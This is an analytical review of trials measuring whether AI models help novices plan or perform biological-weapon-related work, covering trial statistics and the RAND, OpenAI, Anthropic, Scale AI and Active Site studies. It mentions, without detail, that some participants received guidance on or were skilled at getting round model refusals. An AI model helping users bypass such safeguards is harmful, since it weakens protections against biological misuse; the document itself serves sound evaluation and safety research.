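| Risk difference | 12 points | 20 points |
| Risk ratio | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Odds ratio | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Power, two-sided test, 5% false alarms | 62% | 77% |
| Power, one-sided test, 5% false alarms | 73% | 85% |
| Power, two-sided test, 0.5% false alarms | 29% | 45% |

The second trial has more power even though its risk ratio is smaller, because its absolute gap is larger. A one-sided test can show that the model helps, but not that it makes people perform worse. It has more power to detect help than a two-sided test, and is a reasonable choice if only help would raise concern.

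Researchers have to guess the success rates before they can choose a sample size, and they may be badly wrong. Active Site planned for success rates of 18.8% in one arm and 40.4% in the other, which gives about 90% power with 75 people per arm and a one-sided test, but the actual rates were far lower in both arms. Larger trials would help. The trial with success rates of 6% and 18% would need about 114 people per arm to reach 80% power with the two-sided 5% test. Many past trials were much smaller, and a comparison by Gupta and colleagues includes laboratory studies with 8 and 10 participants. METR's essay puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million but describes the need for skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, since the work took four people more than a year.

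Recent guidance conflicts on how strict the statistics should be. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because early mistakes can set a bad precedent. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot trial, argues that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. It recommends that researchers instead describe in detail how the model changes people's work, on the grounds that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from these studies.

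Neither position suits a release decision very well. Detailed description is the best use of a trial with ten participants and can explain how a model helps, but developers' thresholds require something close to a yes or no. The stricter false-alarm rate suits a company claiming that its product makes workers more productive, because a false alarm is the main danger there. In a safety trial, missing real uplift may be worse, and the stricter rate would cut the chance of detecting the tripling from 62% to 29%. Developers could reasonably accept more false alarms to reduce misses, provided they set the rate in advance.

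### When a trial finds no uplift

A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that a model has no effect. Suppose five of 75 people succeed in each arm. The risk ratio is exactly 1, which sounds reassuring. With a successes among n₁ people in one arm and c among n₀ in the other, an approximate 95% interval for the risk ratio (RR) is

exp( ln RR ± 1.96√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₀) )

The square root is 0.61, so the interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.3. The data are compatible with anything from the model cutting the success rate by two-thirds to tripling it. Even if nobody in an arm of 75 succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 4%.

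To rule out a given amount of uplift, researchers have to set that amount as a limit beforehand and then check that the whole interval lies below it. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends considering this method, called equivalence testing, when researchers expect little or no effect. Equivalence testing takes many more people. If the limit were a doubling, 15 successes in each arm of 225 people would only just be enough, because the interval would run from 0.5 to 2.0. Researchers have also not agreed on a limit, and Active Site notes that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

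The limit can be a difference instead of a ratio, and this may change the verdict. Five successes in each arm of 75 rule out a gain of more than roughly 9 percentage points, including the 15-point gain that METR's essay gives as an example of what a future trial might find. They don't rule out a tripling from 4% to 12%, which is a gain of only 8 points. A developer could therefore use the same data to report either that it had ruled out a large gain or that it could not rule out a tripling.

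A null result can still be informative, especially if experts recorded their forecasts first. The Active Site result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters consulted, and according to METR's essay, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. But the result applies only to the route tested. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues stressed that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

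### Partial progress and pooled results

When few people finish a task, researchers can learn more by recording how far each person got. A model might help people start sooner or reach a later stage, and more of them could then succeed if they had more time. Active Site registered an intermediate milestone for each task and ran an exploratory analysis that divided the work into smaller steps.

The exploratory analysis used ordinal regression, which summarises progress through all the steps of a task in one odds ratio. Active Site's version assumes that the AI model multiplies the odds of getting past each step by the same amount. Suppose 60 of 75 people with an AI model begin a task, against 45 of 75 without one, but five in each arm finish. The odds ratio is about 2.7 for beginning and 1 for finishing. A single figure between the two would hide that the AI model helped people start but not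 finish. Partial progress is therefore useful evidence about where an AI model helps, but it can't replace a count of how many people completed the task.

Bayesian pooling combines evidence from several tasks. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a range of effects considered plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. A hierarchical model lets the effect vary between tasks but treats the effects as related, which pulls the estimates towards one another. Tasks that many people complete therefore help estimate the effect on tasks that hardly anyone completes. Active Site used this method to estimate that AI models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model and its prior are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.

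Pooling makes better use of scarce data, but it assumes that the effect on easier tasks predicts the effect on harder ones. If a model explains routine techniques well but diagnoses unusual failures badly, the pooled figure will overstate its help where people most often get stuck. The opposite error is also possible. With only five tasks, it is hard to estimate how much the effect varies between them, so the prior has more influence. Active Site also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which makes it weaker evidence than a registered endpoint. A figure for a typical task also doesn't apply to a sequence of tasks. If a model multiplied the chance of success on each of three independent tasks by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7.

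## Planning trials with novices and mixed groups

The first planning trials, published in January 2024, found no statistically significant uplift, while later ones found considerable uplift. Models improved in between, but researchers also changed the tasks, the grading and the kind of participant, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better models.

### The first trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial in which 12 teams of three people each wrote a plan for a biological attack. The teams worked on four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two others also had a language model from summer 2023. RAND identified the two models only as A and B. Each team was supposed to include a strategist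 and people with experience in biology and language models, so the groups were mixed. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. Both models kept their safeguards, but teams received guidance on getting round refusals.

Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met to discuss their disagreements, then gave final scores for biological feasibility (B) and operational feasibility (O). RAND combined the two into a viability score:

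V = √(B × O)

This formula gives a plan that is strong on one side and weak on the other a lower score than an ordinary average would. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37 instead of 2.88.

Viability scores averaged 3.30 with a model and 3.52 with the internet alone. If the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The published team scores give a 95% interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of having a model, so the trial could not rule out a gain of about 0.8 points.

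Mouton and colleagues nonetheless concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what models could usefully help with, but their evidence is too thin to support this. The trial had only four control teams, and one of them spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. Model A refused to answer many detailed questions, and most of its teams resorted to search engines, so their scores are poor evidence of the model's knowledge. Model B gave more information, but its users had to check its facts. One team reported getting the information it needed from model B and then received the lowest score of the 12.

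Differences between teams probably mattered more than the models did. RAND added three teams to one scenario and gave them all access to a model. Two had little experience with biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at bypassing safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. According to the team and its chat records, however, the biology in its plan came mainly from reading published papers carefully. The graders also didn't discuss its plan, and discussion had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND had no control teams with matching backgrounds, so these three results don't measure uplift.

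A more telling result is that none of the plans was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack. But plans with similar scores may have failed for different reasons, as Walsh (2024) points out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. For example, if a model helped a team remove one of three fatal flaws, the plan would still be unworkable and its score might hardly change.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with more people and narrower tasks. The participants were 50 experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, while the other half used only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a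 biological threat. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and the median participant finished in about three. Specialists scored the answers on ten-point scales without knowing which participants had used GPT-4.

With GPT-4, mean accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness, meaning how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI found no clear effect on the originality of the answers, the time people took or how difficult they found the tasks. It also warned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect how the answers were written, since chatbots tend to write at length, while someone who searches the web may find a detail without writing it down.

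The experts gained more than the students, but the two groups used different models, so the comparison doesn't show that experts benefit more from the same model. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts'. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so their results are weak evidence about true novices.

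### The dispute over OpenAI's statistics

OpenAI tested each outcome separately for each task and each group. Five outcomes, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. To limit false alarms, OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons:

0.05 / 50 = 0.001

Correcting for all 50 comparisons would lower the p-value threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

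Critics cited this footnote to argue that the trial had one obvious question, whether access to the model made people's answers more accurate, and that a single question needs no correction. In their view, OpenAI had made a real sign of danger look like a null result by correcting for dozens of side questions.

The critics are right that the correction was severe. With 25 people in each arm, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.1% level, the same chance requires a very large gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated, as accuracy and completeness probably are. But OpenAI listed five outcomes without making any primary, so anyone who singles out total accuracy afterwards is choosing the most striking result.

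GPT-4 may have helped somewhat, especially the experts given the unrestricted version, but the trial was too small to be sure. OpenAI interpreted the results similarly, describing the uplift as "at most" mild. The company could have avoided most of the dispute by naming total accuracy as its primary endpoint in advance and treating the other comparisons as exploratory.

### Anthropic's acquisition trials

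In 2025, Anthropic had novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon and reported the trials in the system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The company had set numerical cut-offs for judging the results. In March 2025, it reported that its model gave novices some benefit, but even the best plan written with the model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. The uplift in the later trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards.

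A plan with a fatal error can still score highly. If a rubric gives equal marks to ten essential steps, a plan that gets nine of them right scores 90% but would not work. OpenAI's rubric partly addressed this by withholding marks for later steps when a participant had missed an earlier one. A developer that reports average scores should also report how many plans had no fatal errors, since a rise in the average could come entirely from plans that still would not work.

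The trials before 2026 were also small. *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks* criticises earlier work, including Anthropic's, for testing one model at a time, giving participants less time and having as few as 8 to 10 of them. With ten people in each arm, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 1.3 standard deviations.

### Larger effects on questions with known answers

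Researchers from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities designed the 2026 trial to answer these criticisms. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, on subjects such as troubleshooting virology experiments, handling human pathogens and writing code for laboratory robots. They defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. This screening may have been imperfect, since one participant mentioned past work in a wet laboratory in their notes.

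The trial was effectively two experiments. In the first, ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology or film, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and with the internet alone. In the second, another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the coding tasks and a long virology exercise. Most did only one task, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one condition.

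Alternating conditions uses ten people efficiently because each serves as their own control. But what participants learned from a model on one question could help them on a later question they answered without it, which would make uplift look smaller. Although the ten answered hundreds of questions between them, they are still a small sample of novices.

People in the model condition could use several leading models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added partway through. The models' normal safeguards seem to have stayed on. Control participants had to avoid AI summaries in search results. Participants had up to 13 hours for the long virology exercise, between four and six hours for three of the other sets, and 90 minutes per question for the remaining four sets.

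After statistical adjustment, novices with models were just over 17% accurate, compared with about 5% for controls, a risk ratio of roughly 3.4. The headline claim that they were 4.16 times as accurate overstates the effect, because 4.16 is an odds ratio. Its 95% interval is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy with models of between 12% and 27% if the control rate is 5%. The effect is still substantial, and much clearer than anything in the 2024 trials.

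Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets, but the size of the gain varied widely. The table gives mean scores as percentages. A dash means that the paper shows the result only in a chart or had no such comparison.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | – |
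| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.1 (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3 | 32.5 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench (practical research questions) | – | 42.2 | – | 60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | – | 27.8 | – | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment task | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

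The low scores partly reflect strict marking. Questions on the three capabilities tests may list four to ten statements, and participants have to identify every correct one. Random guessing would get a four-statement question entirely right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question about 0.1% of the time. A control score of 5% on the virology test therefore suggests that novices with only the internet mostly didn't know the answers. When the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, participants with models still did better than those with only the internet.

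Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline, all except molecular biology. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could not use a language model or ask a colleague. With as much time as the novices, the experts might well have scored higher. The result does show that novices with a model and plenty of time can match experts who have much less time on written questions. This matters because a person planning an attack may not be short of time.

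Long-Form Virology was the exception to the general pattern, with controls scoring slightly but not significantly higher. It was also the longest exercise, with a 13-hour limit, so its result is not evidence that models help people more when they have more time. The researchers suspect that controls did as well because everyone received a scientific paper containing the key information and didn't have to search for it. If they are right, much of the models' help in other exercises came from finding and combining sources, and models help less when someone already has the right document. But the exercise can't settle the question, because only about 15 people attempted it and the researchers accidentally left a required instruction out of the participants' version.

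There is less evidence about how models helped on the other tasks. Participants most often said that explanations of concepts helped most. The researchers suggest that correcting major errors may matter more, because their statistical model estimates that the share of answers with such corrections was 37 percentage points higher when participants used models. This is doubtful because the estimate depends heavily on statistical adjustment. In the raw data, only 17% of participants with models ever recorded correcting a major error, compared with 10% of controls.

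*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post drafted with the help of an AI model, attributes the gap between this trial and the earlier ones mostly to the generous time limits. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since RAND's teams had up to 80 hours per person and showed no gain. The type of task is a more likely reason. RAND asked for an entire plan, which one bad assumption could ruin, while most questions in the 2026 trial had a fixed answer that a model could supply directly. The newer models were also much more capable, and participants could switch to another model if one refused. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the 2026 questions to people with a 2023 model, but none of these trials did so.

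### Why models often did better alone

On most tests, the best model working alone outscored novices who had models to help them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices scored 25.3%, so a novice would have nearly doubled their score by copying the better model's answers.

One reason is that novices could not tell good advice from bad. Coding of participants' notes showed that 83% of those with models tried to verify a model's output, and 52% were unsure which model's answer to trust. Checking is sensible for someone who can judge the evidence, but a novice may end up rejecting a correct answer. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense on questions where the model is right more often than its user.

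Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time and controls about 35%.

The way people asked questions may have contributed too. Models working alone received each question in full and in a standard format, whereas participants asked however they chose. One participant noticed that a model gave different answers depending on whether the prompt included the answer choices.

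Part of the gap arises because the best model for a set of questions is known only after the answers are marked, and participants spread their questions over many models. The most popular one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only a third of all messages. It is fairer to compare the assisted novices with the average model, which they matched almost exactly on the human pathogen test.

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers take this to suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is slight. The set had only 18 questions, so five correct answers would give a score of 27.8%. Some participants had also found questions from the set posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

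Elicitation means getting a model to give the best help it can. In these results, participants fell short of that on many tasks, even though some had experience testing models or writing prompts. Uplift could therefore rise even if the models do not improve, for example if developers build tools that automatically generate good questions and compare several answers.

A cautious developer could treat the model's score when working alone as an estimate of what assisted novices might soon reach. This is reasonable for written questions, because anyone can paste a question into a chatbot and copy the reply. It is less reasonable for a real project, where nobody supplies a well-posed question with a list of possible answers.

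### Whether good answers amount to capability

The main objection to the 2026 trial is that people who answer questions well may still be unable to do anything dangerous. *Novice Uplift?* makes this objection, stressing that the trial took place entirely on a computer and that 17% is a low rate of success. A project also needs many correct answers, so a novice can still be very likely to fail even when models greatly improve the chance of success. Suppose someone needs five answers as difficult as those on the human pathogen test, and that each is independent of the others. At the average scores, a novice with models would get all five right about once in 80 attempts, compared with about once in 80,000 without them.

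The researchers anticipate part of this objection. They confined the study to digital tasks and say that how the results carry over to a physical laboratory is an urgent and open question. Scale AI also notes in its summary of the trial that people would still have to turn the knowledge into action. The researchers reply that the need for expertise has been one of the main barriers to biological weapons, so a tool that supplies it widens the pool of people who could attempt misuse, even if other obstacles remain. They want governments and developers either to show that released models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to strengthen the safeguards before wide release.

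This reply is persuasive about knowledge. The trial is good evidence that models from 2025 helped novices answer specialist questions they could not otherwise answer, including some about practical troubleshooting, which is closer to laboratory judgement than textbook facts are. But the researchers also suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit skill, which goes beyond their evidence because written questions don't test laboratory work. In the Active Site laboratory trial, which used models of about the same age, novices with models were no more likely than controls to complete the core tasks.

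The trial's evidence on safeguards also falls short of the researchers' conclusion. They report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty overcoming safeguards, and conclude that current protections hardly hinder misuse. The figure comes from coding participants' notes for complaints, so it includes anyone who never met a refusal or didn't mention one. *Novice Uplift?* objects that most of the questions were too harmless to provoke refusals. The trial's own data partly support this objection, because when the researchers gave the more sensitive Long-Form Virology exercise to four models working alone, two refused most or all of the prompts.

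The researchers also argue that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Novices' overconfidence makes this believable, but the trial did not compare wrong answers with refusals. Wrong answers would also mislead legitimate scientists whose questions resemble dangerous ones, and those scientists might never find out why their experiments failed.

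## Laboratory trials with novices

To find out whether good written answers carry over to practical work, researchers have to test beginners in a laboratory. Two trials published in the winter of 2025–26 did this with harmless materials. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, ran a pilot with ten people, and Active Site ran a trial with 153.

### The Los Alamos pilot

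*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an experiment in which the Los Alamos team recruited ten of the laboratory's own employees, none of whom had done laboratory work in biology. Five had only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Over about three days, each person had to put a ready-made piece of DNA into laboratory bacteria, grow them and get them to produce a precursor of insulin. Anyone who failed could try once more.

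On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After second attempts, the gap narrowed to four against three. When the team tested the samples for the protein, they found it in those from three people with o1 and two without. If o1 had made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance half the time. With five people in each group, the gap would have to be at least four successes to be statistically significant, even on a one-sided test at the 5% level.

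The team also helped participants who got stuck. A specialist might help them write another prompt or explain how to approach the second attempt. This let everyone continue, but it probably narrowed the gap between participants with and without a model, because those without one needed the help more.

The team's observations are more useful than its success rates. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could process video and speak. They found it distracting, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had none. Switching to the text-based o1 seemed to solve this, though volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down. Evidently, a model can give sound advice on biology and still fail to help a beginner use a particular machine. The team suggests that developers could hinder misuse by making models refuse to give specific instructions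 for common laboratory equipment. That looks like a poor tradeoff, since it would frustrate students and technicians who use the same machines, while the manufacturers' manuals would stay online.

For larger trials, the team recommends a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because a task most people can finish unaided leaves little room for uplift. It also recommends dividing the task into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before, so researchers can see which segments cause difficulty.

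Its rule for sample size is less convincing. The team proposes a model group about as large as the inverse of the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group would have 100 people, which is meant to catch uplift that succeeds about 1% of the time. But there is no obvious reason why an attacker's chance of giving up should match that success rate. A group of 100 also has only a 63% chance of including even one such success, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people.

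### How Active Site set up its trial

Active Site ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, about four in five participants were undergraduates and half came from a biological field. Most had little laboratory experience, scoring 10 or lower on a 30-point survey. The 127 participants who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, one standard deviation above the general average. The participants were therefore not typical members of the public, and people without their education would probably have done worse in either arm of the trial.

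The five tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants first learned to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. In the three core tasks, they had to keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth (cell culture), join pieces of DNA into two larger molecules (cloning), and get cells to produce a harmless virus that can't replicate on its own. The last task was to measure the amount of a given piece of RNA in a sample.

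Active Site gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and had to find a protocol, work out which machines to use and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. Everyone received safety training and an introduction to AI, but no other teaching. Participants in the model arm used leading models from mid-2025 without safety classifiers.

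One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include companies that made the models. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board and commented on the design, but Active Site states that funders had no authority over it.

### Who completed the tasks

Nine of the 153 people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. The table gives results for everyone, grouped by the arm Active Site assigned them to. The P values come from one-sided tests of whether models helped.

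| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
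| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

For the core tasks together, the 95% interval for the difference between the arms runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet arm to 6.9 points in favour of the model arm. The interval excludes the gain of nearly 22 points that Active Site designed the trial to detect, but it includes a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13%.

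Cell culture came closest to a clear effect. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). People with models also needed fewer attempts and succeeded about six days sooner on average, counting those who never succeeded as having taken the whole study. But Active Site tested four secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, reasoning that each measured a separate skill, and the success rates above exclude people who dropped out. Models probably helped with cell culture, but this evidence is weaker than a significant result on a primary endpoint would have been.

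More than half of the beginners in the control arm learned from the internet alone how to keep cultured cells alive and free of contamination. This is surprising, because people usually learn such skills from a mentor. Active Site describes the rate as much higher than anticipated, although its planning figure for the control arm was 53%.

The group with models seems to have lost its advantage at cloning. Fourteen people with models produced the virus, compared with nine without, but only four of the 14 completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the nine. People had to pass cell culture before starting on the virus, so those who produced it but didn't complete all three tasks must not have completed cloning. With so few people, this pattern could be due to chance.

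Active Site's pooled estimate of the effect on a typical task was a ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that models helped at all. For the core sequence, the pooled estimate was 1.32. This is higher than the raw ratio of 0.79 because the estimate also uses results from tasks on which the model arm did better.

### Progress through the steps

Active Site also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model arm was ahead on every step except the completion of cloning. In a separate statistical model for each task, the probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%.

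A lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps within a task are not independent. Anyone who reached the fifth step also counts towards the four before it, so a few extra people at the start can put one arm ahead for several steps in a row. The early steps were also easy, such as telling staff that one had begun and requesting materials, whether or not they were the right ones. In the cloning task, people with models submitted their first requests sooner than controls but asked for the right materials at about the same rate.

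Results were more mixed on the milestones that Active Site registered in advance, one for each task. In cell culture, 75% of people with models reached the milestone, against 64% of those without. The figures were 29% against 24% in cloning, 18% against 9% in measuring RNA, and 13% for both groups in virus production. None of these differences was statistically significant. The virus milestone was also a poor measure of partial progress, because 14 people with models passed the full task but only ten reached its supposed halfway point. The milestone used a different measurement from the final test, and Active Site had lowered the final pass mark.

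On balance, models probably helped more people get started and helped some of them get further. That would matter little if nearly everyone fails at the remaining steps.

### The shortfall in power and the forecasts

Active Site's sample was too small because its planning figures were wrong. In pilot simulations of cloning, 58.5% of controls and 85.5% of people with models had succeeded, so Active Site expected models to help most with cloning. In the trial, cloning was the only task on which the model arm did worse than controls. Active Site expected models to raise success in cell culture only from 53% to 58%, but cell culture showed the clearest gain.

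Because only 6.6% of controls completed the core tasks, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). The Los Alamos team advises that almost nobody in the control group should finish, and the core tasks came close to that. The advice works well if a model turns near-certain failure into frequent success. If the model helps only modestly, very few people finish in either arm, and the comparison depends on one or two of them.

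Forecasters also misjudged the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models.

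| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although they knew the work best. Their forecasts suggest that they overestimated novices in general more than they overestimated models, since they expected models to raise the success rate only from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters expected it to double. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how many ways there are to get it wrong. The groups were small, though, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

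When Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters the results, 65 responded, and 26 of those lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. If Active Site repeated the trial with newer models, the median forecast was that 7% of participants with access to models would complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

### How participants used the models

People in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Aseptic technique and what healthy cells look like may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. The comparison slightly understates the models' usefulness, because participants divided their time among several models, while YouTube has no close rival. Participants with access to models used them more often than any one website, but they still turned to videos often.

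Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models came to think that the models helped them less, while those without models grew more convinced that a model would have helped. The second group had not tried the work with a model and so could not check this belief, and the same may have been true of many outside observers.

Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). Those who used models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 0.71 to 2.73 for each standard deviation of use. Active Site takes this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success, but the interval is too wide to support that conclusion. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would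 hide a benefit.

Ability had a clearer effect. The odds of succeeding at cell culture rose by a factor of 1.9 for each standard deviation in non-verbal reasoning, while prior laboratory experience made almost no difference within this inexperienced group. Access to models raised the odds by a factor of about 1.8, so by this rough comparison, the best models of mid-2025 helped about as much as an extra standard deviation in reasoning, although participants took the reasoning test only at the end of the study.

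### What Active Site supplied and left out

Active Site supplied the building, machines and materials, so participants never had to buy anything, avoid a supplier's checks or set up a laboratory. Active Site also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, particularly cloning, so nobody had to make a product from start to finish. A beginner starting from nothing would have been less likely to succeed than the trial's participants, of whom 5% to 7% completed the core tasks.

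Other conditions made the work harder than it might be in reality. The trial banned outside help and set an eight-week limit, but someone outside the trial might have a friend in a laboratory who could help, or a year to spend on the work.

These choices affect the uplift as well as the success rates, though it is hard to say in which direction. Choosing equipment, planning purchases and ordering the stages mostly require knowledge, and planning trials suggest that models help most with knowledge. If so, Active Site left out some of the work where models would have helped most. But a model can't make a supplier deliver or a landlord ignore the work. Active Site warns against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

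### What the transcripts revealed

Some people took Active Site's result as confirmation that tacit skill is the main obstacle, while others thought the models of 2025 were not good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report evidence that favours the second explanation, at least for cloning. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models. They concentrated on a decision that takes no manual skill, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them before doing any cloning.

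Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 requested materials, and Active Site counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 of those 56 people went on to complete the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the lab work.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, according to their notebooks. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41% instead of the 21% that the original count implied. Of the 48 who failed, 31 were following a plan that could not have worked.

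The cause was often bad advice from the models, which, according to Active Site, frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice was unlikely to notice such a mistake at first and might discover it only after days of work. The 76 people without models had to make the same choice, and 14 of them completed the task, so the models' advice was apparently no better overall than what a beginner could work out with the internet.

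Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Older models also gave much worse advice when the question was badly written, and this problem is smaller in newer models. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who often don't know which details to include.

This reanalysis provides little evidence about manual work, since the researchers chose the step partly because they expected models to be good at it. They also acknowledge that people with a wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who found the right plan may have been more careful or more able than the rest, in which case 41% overestimates how many people overall would succeed with good advice. And 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still didn't finish, so bench work remained a serious obstacle, though a smaller one than the published numbers had suggested.

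Suppose, optimistically, that better models had given all 60 people a workable plan and that 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have completed cloning, compared with 18% of controls. That would be substantial uplift on the task where the models of 2025 provided none. However, it would be uplift on only one task, and a trial of the same size would have only about a 62% chance of detecting it.

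### Other laboratory evidence from the UK

The UK's AI Security Institute has also done hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* lists the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) among a handful of earlier laboratory studies that were brief, had ten or fewer participants, or both. Such studies can show that some novices succeed with a model's help, but, like the Los Alamos pilot, they provide little evidence of how many would have succeeded without it.

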